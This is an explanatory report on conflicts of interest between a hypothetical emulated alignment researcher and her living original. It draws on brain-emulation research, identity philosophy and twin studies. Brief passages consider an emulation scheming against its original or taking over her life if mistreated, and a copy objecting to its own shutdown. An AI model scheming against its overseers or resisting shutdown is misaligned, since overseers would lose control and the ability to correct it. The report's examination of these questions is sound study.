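# Conflicts of interest between an emulated researcher and the living original

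## What is an emulated researcher, and why would the living original be asked to check it?

An emulated researcher would be a computer model of one scientist's mind, close enough to think and act as that scientist would. Nobody has built one. The idea comes up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because some of its researchers fear that AI will advance faster than the work of making it safe. A laboratory that could copy a trusted researcher could run the copy faster than a human brain works, or run many copies at once. The scientist who was copied (the original) might still be alive and working in the same building, and she would be the obvious person to ask how good the copy is.

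The original and the copy may want things they cannot both have, in which case the original has a stake in the result of the check. No such pair exists, so the evidence on how they would get along consists of argument, analogy and experiments on similar cases.

### Two routes to a copy

A laboratory might scan the researcher's brain and build a running model from the scan, which is what people usually mean by an emulation. Or it might skip the scan and build a trained imitation, a system trained on records of her behaviour (papers, emails, recorded meetings) until it acts like her.

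Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, draw a related distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the target system for the same inputs. An emulation does so by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary, which may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

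This is a thought experiment, and a researcher leaves behind much more than a diary, but the record would still lack some things that matter. Few people write down why they quietly dropped a project, or how far they would bend under pressure from an employer. A trained imitation would preserve her style, her published views and many of her habits of argument. It would have to guess at the rest, including much of what her colleagues trust in her.

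Scanning is the more ambitious and more demanding route. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a process in which scientists first record neural activity in a living brain. They then fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, image the sections and trace every neuron and synapse. Finally, they fit a computer model to both sets of data and test it against recordings they held back. Scientists do the mapping after death, and it destroys the brain, so a person copied this way could not check the emulation. If the original is alive, the emulation must be either a trained imitation or the product of a scanning method that does not yet exist.

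### Copying the people one already trusts

Anna Salamon gave an early statement of the proposal in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She takes emulation to mean copying specific individuals so exactly that the copies share their behaviour and goals. Such copies would be "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs", since they would start out with human values. Their other advantage is speed. If a developer had a four-year lead over its rivals and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand years of working time to design safety measures. But Salamon noted that emulated researchers would probably go on to build more powerful AI, and that edited minds could quickly become inhuman. She also mentioned that one could save a copy at a moment of peak productivity and reboot it whenever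 it began to feel different, which would be convenient for the employer but possibly bad for the copy.

David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, proposed a more concrete plan, which he called the first he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is a written dialogue about the plan between him, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and an organiser who posts as jacobjacob. The organiser argued that one would "simply" run alignment researchers faster, instead of slowing AI down or making the researchers more productive. OpenAI was then planning to build an automated alignment scientist, and the organiser said a key difference was that one "might plausibly think" an upload of human origin comes with a better alignment guarantee than a language model. Davidad's own part in the dialogue deals mostly with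 biology and cost.

Davidad estimated that imaging one human brain in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes and $120 billion. The estimate assumed that technicians would swell the brain tissue elevenfold in each dimension so that light microscopes could pick out its synapses. X-ray imaging at synchrotrons, a kind of particle accelerator, might reduce the cost to $3 billion, but only if researchers can infer which receptor proteins cells and synapses carry from their shapes and sizes.

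The dialogue is more useful on where the guarantee would come from. The organiser asked about the shortcut of training a large model to predict a person's neural activity the way language models predict text. Thiergart thought this would weaken the grounds for expecting human-like alignment, because the model might match a brain's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in new situations. Another participant agreed that neural data would carry more information than words about the underlying processing, but still saw misgeneralisation as a big possibility. On this reasoning, the guarantee comes from copying the mechanism, and a trained imitation gets a weaker version at best. But with present methods, the route that best supports the argument from trust leaves no living original to check the emulation.

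Even with a perfect scan, a trustworthy person yields a trustworthy copy only if three conditions hold. The copy must closely match her at the moment of copying (fidelity). Her trustworthiness must come from her mind rather than from her circumstances, such as colleagues who would notice misconduct or a career she could lose. The copy must also stay trustworthy as its experiences make it increasingly different from her (divergence). One of the dialogue's unanswered questions concerns software that fails to reproduce the way synapses change with experience. The resulting upload might resemble the patient known as H.M., who could not form new memories. Such a copy would hardly diverge, but it would be of little use as a researcher.

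### Where the technology stands in 2026

The most complete results concern small animals. In September 2026 Google, the HHMI Janelia research campus and partners presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain describe in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (2026). It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and within days programmers had simulations built from it apparently playing video games. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) examines how these demonstrations work and concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes or how each neuron responds electrically, so anyone who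 builds a simulation from it has to guess, borrow or fit those values. In many of the demonstrations, a trained component produced most of the behaviour.

The company Eon Systems had already claimed more in March 2026, when it announced that it had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model rested on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and that Eon had not released the new part, which linked the model to the body. A rebuttal, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, asked how the model could steer a body when it seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

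Two weeks after the announcement, another group showed why a video is weak evidence that a brain has been copied accurately. The group used a network based on the wiring of a nematode worm to make a digital fly walk, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. According to the reviews of *The digital sphinx* in the journal eLife, they used reinforcement learning to train an interface between the worm network and the fly body until the body walked. Lifelike behaviour can therefore come from the trained part around a copied brain, even when the brain belongs to the wrong species.

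In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng points out that scientists have not managed to emulate the worm's brain activity, even though it has only 302 neurons and they have long had its full wiring diagram. Part of the difficulty is recording enough neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone has recorded more than 90% of them simultaneously, and for the worm the figure is about half.

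The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its some 16,000 neurons. Simulations at full human scale exist, but only as feasibility tests. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), describes a 2024 effort at Fudan University that ran 86 billion simple model neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution far too coarse to show cells. The model covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed, whereas the proposal to copy researchers needs a model that runs faster than a brain.

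Forecasts vary widely even for the intermediate steps. Schons thinks recent advances could make a full wiring map of a mouse brain possible in about five years, while the McGovern Institute cites an estimate of 10 to 15 years. Schons puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and allows an error of 20 to 50 years. He expects the first emulations to be generic, because scientists will have to pool data from many brains to get enough, and he regards a model with one individual's memories and personality as a later, more speculative step. The newest large project also pools data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford plans to train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each. The project's main instruments, which include functional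 MRI, cannot resolve single neurons.

AI laboratories in 2026 automate research with general models, not copies of particular people. If something like a copied researcher arrives in the next decade, it will probably be a model trained to imitate a particular person. This kind of copy leaves the original alive and most needs her to check it.

### What the original would be asked to do

The living original is useful as a checker because she knows things that no record contains. She can ask the copy about a conversation that nobody wrote down and tell whether it remembers the conversation or is inventing a plausible answer, which an outside examiner often could not do. She also knows the research field, and the laboratory already trusted her enough to copy her.

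A laboratory could easily give the living original several jobs and call them all "checking the copy". As validator, she would test whether the copy is faithful to her, mainly at the start. As overseer, she would review its work and conduct for as long as it runs, with the power to correct or stop it. She might also be the authority on what the researcher thinks, so that when colleagues want to know whether the researcher endorses a plan, her answer counts rather than the copy's. Being competent at one of these jobs doesn't make her competent at the others. She might recognise a faithful copy on the first day but be unable to follow its mathematics three months later, and her authority over her own views doesn't help her judge whether the copy's code is safe.

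This report uses one example throughout. On day 0, a laboratory copies an alignment researcher without harming her, and she keeps her job. The copy remembers her life up to that day and knows that it is a copy. It runs ten times as fast as she does, so it gains ten months of experience in one calendar month. At the end of that month, it has a substantial result. The laboratory asks the original researcher whether the copy is still sound, whether the result is right, and whether to keep the copy running.

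She now has what professional ethics calls a conflict of interest. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave the standard account in a 1993 article for physicians, *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*. A professional's duties define her primary interest, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study. She also has secondary interests, such as income or standing, which are usually legitimate in themselves. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions under which a secondary interest tends to distort her judgement about the primary one. A doctor with shares in a drug company therefore has a conflict even if she acts in good faith and every prescription she writes is correct. Thompson wanted rules to be based on circumstances because motives are hard for outsiders to see, and often hard for the person who has them. A conflict is more serious the more likely the distortion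 is and the more harm it would cause.

In the example, the researcher's primary duty is to judge the copy accurately, because other people will act on her report. Her secondary interests arise from four disputes with the copy: who gets credit for the work, whose reputation depends on it, whether the copy continues to exist, and which of them speaks for the person's views.

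## Why would two people with the same mind want different things?

On day 0 the researcher and her copy have the same memories, opinions and ambitions. They can still want incompatible things, because some of those ambitions are about whoever has them. Both may think "I want to be credited for this work", but each means itself by "I", so crediting one does not give the other what it wants.

### Desires that mention oneself

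Philosophers call such attitudes *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had already believed that somebody was making a mess, but he only stopped to look in his own trolley when he came to believe "I am making a mess". David Lewis argued in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) that the object of such an attitude is a property one ascribes to oneself, rather than a statement about the world. On his account, the researcher and the copy have exactly the same desire, to be someone who gets credit, but one of them may get credit while the other gets none.

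In a desire such as "I want the problem solved," the "I" only identifies who has the desire, and the same event satisfies it whoever that is. If the copy solves the problem, the original has what she wanted. The two therefore share desires of this kind after copying, and a researcher who had no others would have no reason to quarrel with a newly made copy.

The self-regarding desires of the original and the copy conflict only over things that they cannot both fully have, such as first authorship, a particular job or a marriage. The person had one of each before the copying, and both now remember having it. Wanting to be free of pain causes no such conflict, because both can be. In the forum post *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self*, a writer who signs as Usul grants that a copy might be an ally and might pursue his altruistic goals better than a stranger would.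 He also expects that it would want his wife, resent the time she spent with him and feel entitled to his belongings, as he would in its place.

A researcher may not know how much of her motivation is self-regarding. Before she is copied, "the problem gets solved through my work" and "I solve the problem" describe the same event, so she has never had to choose between them. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) writes that he wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, and adds, "I don't just want them to be solved". Someone can work on a problem for decades out of what feels like concern for the problem, and discover only when a copy solves it first that she also wanted to solve it herself.

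It is less obvious how a mind comes to favour itself in the first place, and the answer affects what a copy would inherit. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, set out three ways to build a selfish agent in *Where do selfish values come from?* Applied to the researcher, they have different consequences:

- An agent may care only about its own perceptions. If someone copies it, there are two streams of perceptions, and each agent cares about its own from the start.
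- An agent may contain, from its creation, a detailed description of the individual whose welfare counts. If the description picks out the woman with the human body, her copy will go on caring about her and give itself no special weight.
- An agent may begin by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. The original and the copy would then count equally for each other until one saw the laboratory ceiling and the other saw something else.

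Dai ruled out the built-in description for humans, since nobody is born with one. He thought that people either have one of the other two designs or once had one and have since fixed their values in place. If he is right, the copy would probably start to value itself, rather than the original, almost immediately. A commenter on the post replied that a mind needs no detailed description of itself because it can use a pointer. He compared this to a number in a computer's memory that gives the position of some data in a file. If someone moves the number to a different computer, it refers to whatever data is at that position there. The word "I" would work the same way, because the copying process would reproduce the pointer perfectly but it would now refer to the copy.

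Another reply under Dai's post shows how quickly such an agent changes its mind. A person is about to be copied, and one of her two successors will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. If she is an egoist, she wants that successor to give the two units away, because she regards both successors as her own future. Afterward, the successor that chooses is also an egoist, and keeps the one unit. The person would have liked to change her character before the procedure, which is one reason to consider an agreement made in advance.

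The reversal doesn't depend on one controversial theory of identity. Weber, in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*, follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in holding that a person who is about to split in two has reason to care about each successor as she cares about her own future, even if neither is strictly identical to her. But this reason applies only to successors, and after the split neither is the other's successor, so neither has a comparable reason to care about the other.

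Formal theory is of limited help in understanding copies. Dai's example of an agent that cares about its perceptions is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns about any environment and maximises its reward. One commenter argued that AIXI cannot represent a copy of itself, because it considers only worlds that a computer could simulate and no computer could run AIXI. Another objected that AIXI is only the definition of a strategy, so asking what it understands is the wrong question. Either way, it is a poor guide to two people who each know the other exists.

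### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation shows how much self-regard it takes to produce a disagreement. The numbers are invented. Suppose the original and the copy must choose between two research plans. Plan X follows the copy's new approach. Plan Y follows an older idea of the original's and would give a slightly worse result. Each of them scores a plan by the same formula:

score = S + b × (own credit + k × the other's credit)

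Here S is the value of the result, b is the weight the person gives to credit compared with results, and k is the weight she gives to the other's credit compared with her own. At k = 0 she ignores the other's credit, and at k = 1 she values it as much as her own. In this example, b = 5 and k = 0 for both.

| Plan | Result S | Original's credit | Copy's credit | Original's score | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
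| X | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 + 5 × 0.2 = 11 | 10 + 5 × 0.8 = 14 |
| Y | 9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9 + 5 × 0.8 = 13 | 9 + 5 × 0.2 = 10 |

The original prefers Y and the copy prefers X, although they have exactly the same values. Swapping the two credit columns would also swap their preferences. The copy's preference for X is therefore not evidence that the laboratory copied the original badly, since a perfect copy would prefer X for the same reason that the original prefers Y.

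Choosing X over Y adds 1 to the result but moves 0.6 of the credit from the original to the copy. The original prefers X if 1 is greater than 0.6 × b × (1 − k), or b(1 − k) is less than about 1.67. The copy gets both a better result and more credit, so it prefers X at any value of b, provided it does not care more about the original's credit than about its own.

They can get below that line if b is small or if each cares enough about the other's credit. If b is 1.5, they agree on X even if neither cares at all about the other. If b is 5, the original must value the copy's credit at more than two thirds of her own. A laboratory could therefore look for a researcher who cares little about credit, or hope for one who would be nearly as pleased by her copy's success as by her own. The first seems only slightly easier to check before copying, because ambitious people often learn to talk as if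 they cared only about the work.

The threshold also depends on how much the plans' results differ. If plan Y gave a result of 9.9 instead of 9, the original would prefer X only if b(1 − k) were below 0.17, so even a modest wish for recognition would make her prefer Y. Self-regard mostly decides close calls, and the loss it causes in any one decision is limited. With b = 5 and k = 0, the original would give up at most 3 units of result to get the larger share of the credit. But a researcher who reviews a copy's work will face many close calls, and the small losses could add up if they all run in the same direction.

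The original and the copy can agree and still both be biased. Suppose a plan Z has a result of 11 but gives all the credit to an outside team. If k = 1 and b = 5, both the original and the copy score X at 15, Y at 14 and Z at 11. They agree on X, and the laboratory loses Z, the best plan. In the discussion of Usul's post, one commenter described copies as far closer kin than any actual relative, and imagined each person and an army of their copies opposing the person's siblings and the siblings' copies. Such loyalty might be a problem for a laboratory that relies on the original's independence.

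### Divergence

So far we have assumed that the two minds are identical. If they diverge, that can create a separate conflict between them, even if neither cares about credit.

They may come to believe different things. If b is zero, only the result counts. After ten months of work, the copy might have learned something that makes it rate plan Y at 11, while the original still rates it at 9. They would then disagree about which plan is better, though both want only the best result. Evidence could settle such a dispute if the copy can explain what it learned and the original can follow the explanation.

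They may also come to value different things, and then more evidence will not necessarily resolve the disagreement. The copy might lose interest in a question that the original still finds central, or grow more willing to take risks. It might care more about credit after spending months producing work that appears under her name. In each case, an outsider would see the copy recommend one plan and the original another, just as they would if the cause were simple self-interest.

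Speed makes the divergence worse. A commenter on Wyeth's post said that he had different values ten years ago, so a much faster copy would soon diverge from him. He added that a fast mind would also live differently. For example, conversations with ordinary people would bore it, though it would get better at them. A copy that runs ten times as fast as its original lives through ten years in one calendar year. At the thousandfold speed that Salamon imagined, it would live through about 83 years in a month.

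Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the changes in their own values, and that he feels protective towards the person he was 10 or 15 years ago. The commenter attributed this apparent endorsement mostly to people judging their past changes by their current values, and partly to a habit of justifying old decisions. He guessed that only about a tenth of it was real consistency, meaning that the earlier self would have approved if asked. Wyeth maintained that his past self does endorse his present one, and that values become much more stable after childhood. The commenter partly agreed, but thought that values still change over decades and that people predict these changes badly.

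None of the figures in this exchange are measurements, but it matters who is judging whom. The copy has lived longer since day 0 and may well look back on the original with affection. The laboratory, however, asks the original, who has changed less, whether the copy is still sound. This puts her in much the same position as the earlier self whose approval the commenter doubted. It is also easy to feel affection for a past self because it makes no demands, whereas the original is alive, has a reputation of her own and may want the same authorship as the copy.

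### How much would a copy care about its original?

Wyeth makes the most direct case for optimism. He treats a faster emulation of a person as proof that a more capable agent can share the goals of a less capable one. His "weak upload sufficiency" claim is that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. If it became all-powerful, it would protect her, try to improve her life, and regard any successor that turned against her as its own failure. His "strong upload sufficiency" claim is that the two can be almost perfectly aligned. The emulation might even act purely on the desires the original had before uploading, with no special concern for its own welfare.

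Wyeth is confident in the weak claim. He grants that someone could break the bond, for instance by running an upload 10,000 times faster than everything else until it went insane, but he expects any competent scheme to avoid this. He has seen no solid argument against the claim, though he offers little in its defence beyond his own attitudes. He says he cares roughly equally about future versions of himself, whatever they run on, and thinks this would be almost as true after a split. He thinks the strong claim is approximately true of some people but not others.

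Wyeth lists the goals that he and his emulation would still share. Most of them do not depend on which of the two achieves them: saving the world from catastrophe, settling a famous open problem in computer science, and protecting his family and friends. The last is his wish to be personally involved in all this, which he calls "a bit slippery" because it is unclear how far the emulation's involvement would satisfy the original. He thinks it would do so to a substantial degree, which is a guess about k in the numerical example.

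The weak claim is only that k is above zero, which is not enough to settle a dispute about credit. With b = 5 and k = 0.1, the original scores plan X at 11.4 and plan Y at 13.1, so she still picks the worse plan. Similarly, an emulation that would never let its original come to harm could still fight her over authorship for years. Wyeth's main worry is that AI might kill everyone, and a little concern may do much to prevent that, but a laboratory that wants an honest review of a research result needs much more concern.

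Even if the strong claim is true, the laboratory does not get what it wants. Suppose the copy cared about the original's credit and not at all about its own. It would then score the plans as she does, at 11 and 13, and both would choose plan Y. They would agree perfectly, but the laboratory would get a slightly worse result.

Wyeth concedes that treatment matters. If the original forced the emulation to work constantly for no reward, he writes, it might plausibly scheme against her and try to take over her life, which it would regard as its own. He adds that torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, though he thinks such outcomes can be made rare. He would not exploit his own emulation, but in the running example the laboratory sets the terms, and it made the copy to get more work done. Salamon's idea of restarting a saved copy would limit divergence but give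 every restarted copy a grievance. Someone replying to Wyeth warned that people could fill private servers with emulations and do whatever they liked to them undetected. Wyeth did not dismiss the danger, but thought nobody could predict in detail how a world with emulations would turn out. He hoped the early ones could help shape its rules.

Another commenter asked about people who want themselves, rather than a model or copy, to become powerful or clever. Wyeth's post had already partly addressed this. He thinks that a mind that has to reason about itself will naturally form values that refer to itself. An emulation can carry on such a person's values only if they come to refer to the emulation instead, so that a theorem it proves counts as the person's own. He accepts that this can fail for people whose values are strongly tied to the particular person they are. This seems to be the weakest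 point in the case for optimism about research, because scientists compete for priority and recognition, and the ones a laboratory most wants to copy have usually done well in that competition.

At the other extreme, Wyeth discusses a completely selfless altruist, whose emulation would share his aims. An emulation of one of the altruist's friends might serve those aims just as well, in which case the safety comes from the altruist's character, which copying only preserves. Wyeth suspects that even committed altruists would each build a slightly different ideal world, so a laboratory should not assume that two people who care only about the result want the same one.

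### Evidence from identical twins

Nobody can test these claims on emulations. The nearest human case is identical twins, who start life with almost the same genes and usually grow up in the same home. Researchers can compare them with fraternal twins. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray.

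Frozen Evolution's *Altruistic behavior lowers the biological fitness of its bearer*, an extract from a textbook by the biologist J. Flegr, describes the procedure. The twins sat in different corners of a room, and in each round they each held up a blue marker to cooperate or a red one to betray. If both held up blue, they earned three pence each, and if both held up red, they earned a penny each. If they differed, the twin who held up red earned five pence and the other got nothing. Every pair played 100 rounds, so each twin would earn 300 pence if both always cooperated and 100 if both always betrayed.

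Identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins. In Flegr's account, each round counts as +1 if both twins cooperated, −1 if both betrayed and 0 if only one did. By this measure, cooperation among identical twins rose steadily over the 100 rounds, while among fraternal twins it stayed low throughout. The difference does not seem to come from identical twins being more willing to cooperate in general. *Social development of twins*, a review, cites an earlier study in which Segal and colleagues paired children aged 8 to 12 with a twin they did not know, and found that the identical twins were no more cooperative than the fraternal ones.

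The payoffs allow a rough comparison with the example of the two plans. Suppose a player values her twin's money at k times her own and expects the twin to cooperate. In a single round, cooperating is worth 3 + 3k to her and betraying is worth 5, so she should cooperate only if k is above two thirds. By coincidence, the original needs the same k to choose the better plan when b is 5. But we cannot infer k from the twins' behaviour, because over 100 rounds even a selfish player may cooperate to avoid being punished in the next round. The steady rise in cooperation among the identical pairs fits growing trust as well as it fits strong affection from the start. If each twin had valued the other's money as much as her own, we would expect full cooperation from the start, but the rise means that they began below it.

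A later survey suggests that the extra devotion of identical twins may be modest. In *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017) asked 1,443 Spanish twins by telephone how far they agreed that they would give their life to save their twin. On a scale from 0 to 10, identical twins averaged 7.91 and same-sex fraternal twins 7.44, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The gap between women and men was more than twice as large. The researchers found no difference between identical and fraternal twins in willingness to hit or hurt someone to defend their twin. Saying over the telephone that they would die for a twin also required no sacrifice from respondents, whereas someone loses out in a dispute about authorship.

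Both studies tested the theory of kin selection, which says that natural selection favours helping a relative if the benefit, multiplied by the share of genes in common, exceeds what the helper loses. If genes explain the result, it may not apply to an emulation, which has no genes to pass on. Tornero and colleagues suggest that emotional closeness, or noticing that someone resembles oneself, could produce the effect. A copy might trigger either response, at least if it had a familiar voice. Upbringing could also explain some of the difference, since families may treat identical twins more alike and encourage them to be close. The researchers checked this with twins whose families had mistaken their type. Identical twins whose families took them for fraternal averaged 7.86, and fraternal twins who believed they were identical averaged 7.68. The team took this to support a genetic explanation,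 but the second group contained only 28 people and the gap is small.

An original and a copy might get along better or worse than twins do. They would share memories, convictions and professional loyalties, which twins do not, so one might expect more sympathy between them. But twins have had separate names, friends and possessions since childhood and decades of practice at dividing things, while the original and the copy begin with one life between them and no practice at dividing it. The twins also had equal power in the game, since either could answer a betrayal in the next round. A copy could not respond if the original's report led the laboratory to shut it down.

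## If one of them is shut down, has the person survived?

At the end of the month, the laboratory has to decide whether to keep the copy running. Suppose it decides to shut the copy down, perhaps because the original's report was unfavourable, or because the laboratory would rather spend its computing budget on a newer scan of her. The copy objects that it does not want to die, and the original replies that it won't, because it will survive in her.

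Whether she is right depends on what it takes for a person to survive and why anyone should want to. Philosophers have debated both questions for decades using thought experiments, one of which gives her reply its best support.

### Parfit's argument from division

Derek Parfit asked what would happen to him if he split in two. In the case he called My Division, he is one of three identical triplets. An accident fatally injures his body and his brothers' brains, and surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. Both patients wake up believing that they are Parfit, with his character and what seem to be memories of his life. He reaches this case by steps:

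1. He would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into a brother's body.
2. People do survive strokes and injuries that leave only one half of the brain working.
3. So he would survive if surgeons moved one half of his brain and destroyed the other.
4. In My Division, the surgeons save the other half as well.

Parfit must be both patients, only one of them, or neither. He can hardly be both, because they will lead separate lives. They might meet years later, fail to recognise each other and play tennis, and it would be strange to say that one man was playing against himself. Nothing could make him one rather than the other, since each has an equally good half of his brain. That leaves neither, but he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure.

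Parfit accepts that he would be neither patient but denies that this is bad. His relation to each of them is the same as if the surgeons had destroyed the other half of his brain, and in that case the relation was enough for survival. The only change is that someone else now has the same relation to him. He argued that regarding division as death would be like regarding a drug that doubles one's years of life as death. The only difference is that, in division, the extra years run at the same time.

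Parfit put this as a formula, PI = R + U, where PI is personal identity, R is psychological connectedness or continuity, and U is uniqueness, which means that R holds between the earlier person and only one later person. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering what one did yesterday or carrying out a plan one made then, and it comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Division removes U but not R. If R is nearly all that matters in survival, someone who is about to divide will lose her identity but keep almost everything that matters.

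A critic could challenge the claim that U adds so little, because people care about many things that depend on having no rival. Parfit's reasoning was that U depends on what happens to somebody else, while what matters most about his relation to a future person must lie in the relation itself. But he admitted that both successors would want to write the book he was planning, and that it would be pointless for both to do so. The woman he loved could not give each of them her undivided attention. He treated these as drawbacks of a good outcome that also had gains, since one successor could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, and each could take pride in the other's work. A researcher with strong self-regarding desires might think the drawbacks more serious than Parfit did.

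Parfit doubted that anyone would ever perform the operation, because surgeons could probably never divide the lower brain without damaging it. He considered this only a technical obstacle. Copying a mind into a computer would avoid it, but the two successors would no longer be symmetrical, because after day 0 one still has the researcher's whole brain and body and the other has neither.

### Which of the two is the researcher?

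On the psychological view of identity, a later person is the same as an earlier one if three conditions hold. She must be psychologically continuous with the earlier person, the continuity must have the right kind of cause, and nobody else may be continuous with the earlier person. The result depends on which causes count. If the cause must be the normal one, which involves the continued existence of the same brain, the original is the researcher and the copy is a new person. If any reliable cause counts, both meet the first two conditions, so neither meets the third. Read literally, this means that the researcher stopped existing on day 0 because the emulation started running, even though she was unharmed.

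Few people would accept that, but Parfit thought that questions of this kind could be empty. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, anyone who knew what its members did next had nothing more to discover about whether the old party had ended or carried on as one of the new ones. Similarly, everyone at the laboratory knows there is a woman with her old brain and a program with her memories. The laboratory may have to call one of them the researcher under her employment contract, but it would only be choosing a description.

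A trained imitation has a weaker claim than an emulation. Parfit imagined a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall and later learns from his companion what the companion shouted just before it. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember the shout. His impression is accurate, but it isn't a memory, because it comes from the companion's report. An imitation trained on minutes and emails would "remember" the researcher's meetings in much the same way. Parfit would accept any cause that produced the same psychology, but an imitation that fills gaps in the record with guesses doesn't have quite the same psychology.

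Other philosophers, including Eric Olson, hold that each of us is a human animal, which can continue to exist whatever happens to its memories. On this biological view, only the original has ever been the researcher, so the researcher survives if the copy is shut down. This should not comfort the copy, because if it is anyone at all, it is someone else whose life is about to end.

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory leaves more room for argument. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) sets it out as a series of questions: whether anything later grew out of the earlier person, whether any of these continuers is close enough to count, and, if so, whether one is clearly closer than the rest. The clearly closest continuer can be the same person as before, but if two tie, neither is. Nozick measured closeness on several dimensions and thought that how a person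 weights them helps determine who she is.

On day 0, the original would count as the closer continuation of the researcher on most weightings, because she matches the copy in memory and character and is much closer in body. The difference would normally grow, since after a month she has had one month of change and the copy has had ten. But if a disease destroyed her memory and she had always cared only about her mind, the copy could become the closer of the two. The laboratory could also store a second copy on day 0 and start it a year later. This copy might be closer in character to the researcher of day 0 than either of the others.

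In his 1976 paper "Survival and Identity", David Lewis argued that there had been two people all along, even before the split. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares them to two roads that share their first stretch and then fork. On this view, the researcher who arrived at the laboratory on day 0 was already two people with one body and one stream of thought. Lewis wanted to keep both the common-sense idea that identity matters and Parfit's idea that psychological continuity does. Sider explains in *All the World's a Stage* that Lewis did this by treating psychological continuity as the relation that joins the stages of a single person's life.

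Parfit objected that this gives survival to the wrong person. Suppose one of the two dies soon after the split and the other lives for decades. The one who dies wanted to survive, and it seems no help to him that someone who once shared his thoughts is still alive. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that before the split neither could want survival for himself in particular, because they shared every thought. They could only have a plural wish, either the weak "let at least one of us survive" or the strong "let all of us survive".

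Lewis believed the weak wish was the important one. The two share every wish, so if they had the strong wish, one death would disappoint both. Yet the one who lives on clearly has what he wanted. Lewis also borrowed an example from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*, in which people have their minds recorded from time to time. After a fatal accident, technicians play the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis thought anyone who would be content with this arrangement, apart from misgivings about the new body, must mainly have the weak wish.

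The original could use this argument to tell the copy that they once wanted at least one of them to survive, and that one will. But Lewis's reply depends on their having shared every thought before the split. A month later the copy has thoughts of its own, which may include a wish that it, in particular, should go on, and the original's survival doesn't satisfy that wish.

On most of these views, the researcher still exists after the shutdown, and on the exception she had already stopped existing on day 0. None of them makes her survival depend on whether the laboratory deletes the copy a month later. Even so, the copy could lose something of its own.

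### Do people think one person can be two?

Philosophers usually assume that nobody can be in two places at once. Weaver and Turri (2018), in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, tested whether other people agree. In one experiment, 100 people in the United States read a story online about Derek, who has a teletransporter in his house on Earth. Half of them read that Derek used it only to visit his wife on Venus. The other half read that he wanted to see both his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars, and that a figure stepped out of a machine in each place and was greeted by the woman there. Of this second group, 70% said that Derek hugged both women, and 56% ticked both planets as his location at the end of the story.

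Another experiment was closer to My Division. In its story, surgeons moved the halves of Derek's brain into two new bodies grown from his DNA, and 73% of readers said that he hugged both his wife and his mother. In later experiments, Weaver and Turri found that people still said one person was in two places when the situation lasted up to a week or when the two bodies had changed in different ways.

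Woike and colleagues asked 1,525 people to judge hypothetical accidents that split one person into two. They divided compensation money between the successors or ruled on their claims to an inheritance. Most participants based their decisions on memory, personality and other psychological features, and gave some weight to the body and social relationships. Many said that both successors were the original person.

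These results fit a copied researcher only loosely. In the two teletransporter and brain-transplant stories, no original stays behind who might seem to have a better claim to be Derek. People might answer differently about a researcher who is still at her desk while her emulation runs next door. In those two experiments, Weaver and Turri asked where Derek was and whom he hugged, but not what he would lose if one of his two successors died. Someone who believes that Derek is in both places could say that he survives as long as either successor does, or that killing either one would be killing Derek. Laboratory staff might therefore find "you survive in me" natural and still disagree about whether it justifies the shutdown.

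### The dying man and his replica

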